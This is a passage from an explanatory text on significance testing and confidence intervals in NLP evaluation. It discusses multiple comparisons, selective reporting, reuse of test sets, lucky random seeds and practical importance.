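The Bonferroni correction would put 0.125% of the resampled scores in each tail. With 10,000 resamples, each tail would hold only 12 or 13 scores, so the researcher would need many more resamples for stable bounds. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, since a difference has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96.

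A significance test also can't correct for comparisons that a researcher made but did not report. In the 2014 study, Søgaard and colleagues scored LAPOS and the Stanford tagger in three ways: accuracy on all words, accuracy on words absent from the training data, and the share of sentences without errors. A researcher free to choose among these measures could report a significant difference on nine of the ten kinds of text, instead of three. For the two best English systems of 2003, the p-value was about 15% with the usual F1, but allowing a choice between that score and the F1 for a single type of name lowered it to 2% on average.

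"What's in a p-value in NLP?" estimates that half of all significant results in language processing are false, assuming that about one new idea in ten is a real improvement and that tests detect half of the real ones. It proposes a threshold of 0.25% to make 95% of significant results true, but this assumes that tests would still detect half of the real improvements. A test that detects half of them at the 5% level detects only about 14% at the 0.25% level, and the share of true results is then about 85%. The calculation also leaves out selective reporting, so neither figure describes the published literature.

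Selection can also happen before the test. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants of a program on the test set and publishes the best score. With a standard error of 0.4 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the variants' scores, the published score will be about 0.3 points too high on average. Bounds computed by resampling the winning variant's outputs will centre on that inflated score. Ferrer and colleagues therefore rule out any use of test data during development, including to choose a random seed.

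Test sets that many groups use for years have the same problem on a larger scale. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that researchers gradually adapt their systems to the peculiarities of a standard test set, and that papers that report no improvement on it are rarely published. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) makes a similar argument about random seeds in image classification. Among 10,000 seeds, the best and worst accuracies differed by almost two percentage points. The paper suggests that both trial and error and peer review favour lucky seeds, though it does not claim that all published improvements arise this way.

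Papers often don't give enough information to judge whether a published score came from a lucky run. Palen-Michel and colleagues found that only about two thirds of the papers they surveyed made clear how many runs there were and whether the score was an average or the best. Ma and Hovy's published score of 91.21 is higher than all 86 scores that Reimers and Gurevych obtained with the same program. Luck could explain this, but so could a difference in set-up.

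### Significance and practical importance

With enough test data, even a tiny difference is significant. On Gorman and Bedrick's standard test set of 129,654 tokens, the significant difference between the two taggers is about one token in 770. This is one reason Bestgen prefers a confidence interval for the difference to a significance test, and wants researchers to decide for each task how large a difference would matter. For example, a small gain in accuracy may not justify a program that needs far more computing.

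In one example, Bestgen removed different components from a system that estimates the strength of emotions in tweets and compared the resulting versions by cross-validation, which trains and tests on rotating parts of the data. Each comparison used 20 different random divisions of the data. In three of the six comparisons, the difference was significant for some divisions but not for most. The intervals were more consistent. For those three comparisons, the estimated difference in correlation with human ratings was at most 0.018 and the interval's lower limit never exceeded 0.007, so no division gave good evidence of an important advantage.

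As Bestgen acknowledges, readers can turn an interval back into a test by checking whether it contains zero. A test can also account for practical importance, for example if the null hypothesis is that the lead is at most one point. The interval is still more useful when readers disagree about what counts as important, because each can compare it with their own threshold.

Bestgen also argues that intervals need no Bonferroni correction because they serve as estimates, not tests. That is reasonable for a reader who considers all the intervals. But a reader who picks out the largest of 20 differences will tend to pick one that is too large by chance, and its interval will then be too far from zero.

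Without the other system's outputs, we can approximate a confidence interval for the difference by assuming a correlation between the two systems' scores. For Tjong Kim Sang's lead of 0.54 points over Muñoz and colleagues, a correlation of 0.38 and standard errors of 0.24 points give a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.06 points. Section 20 has 12,335 noun phrases, so the estimated lead corresponds to about 67 more correct phrases, or one in every 30 sentences. The interval corresponds to about 2 to 130 phrases, and it would be wider if it included training variation.
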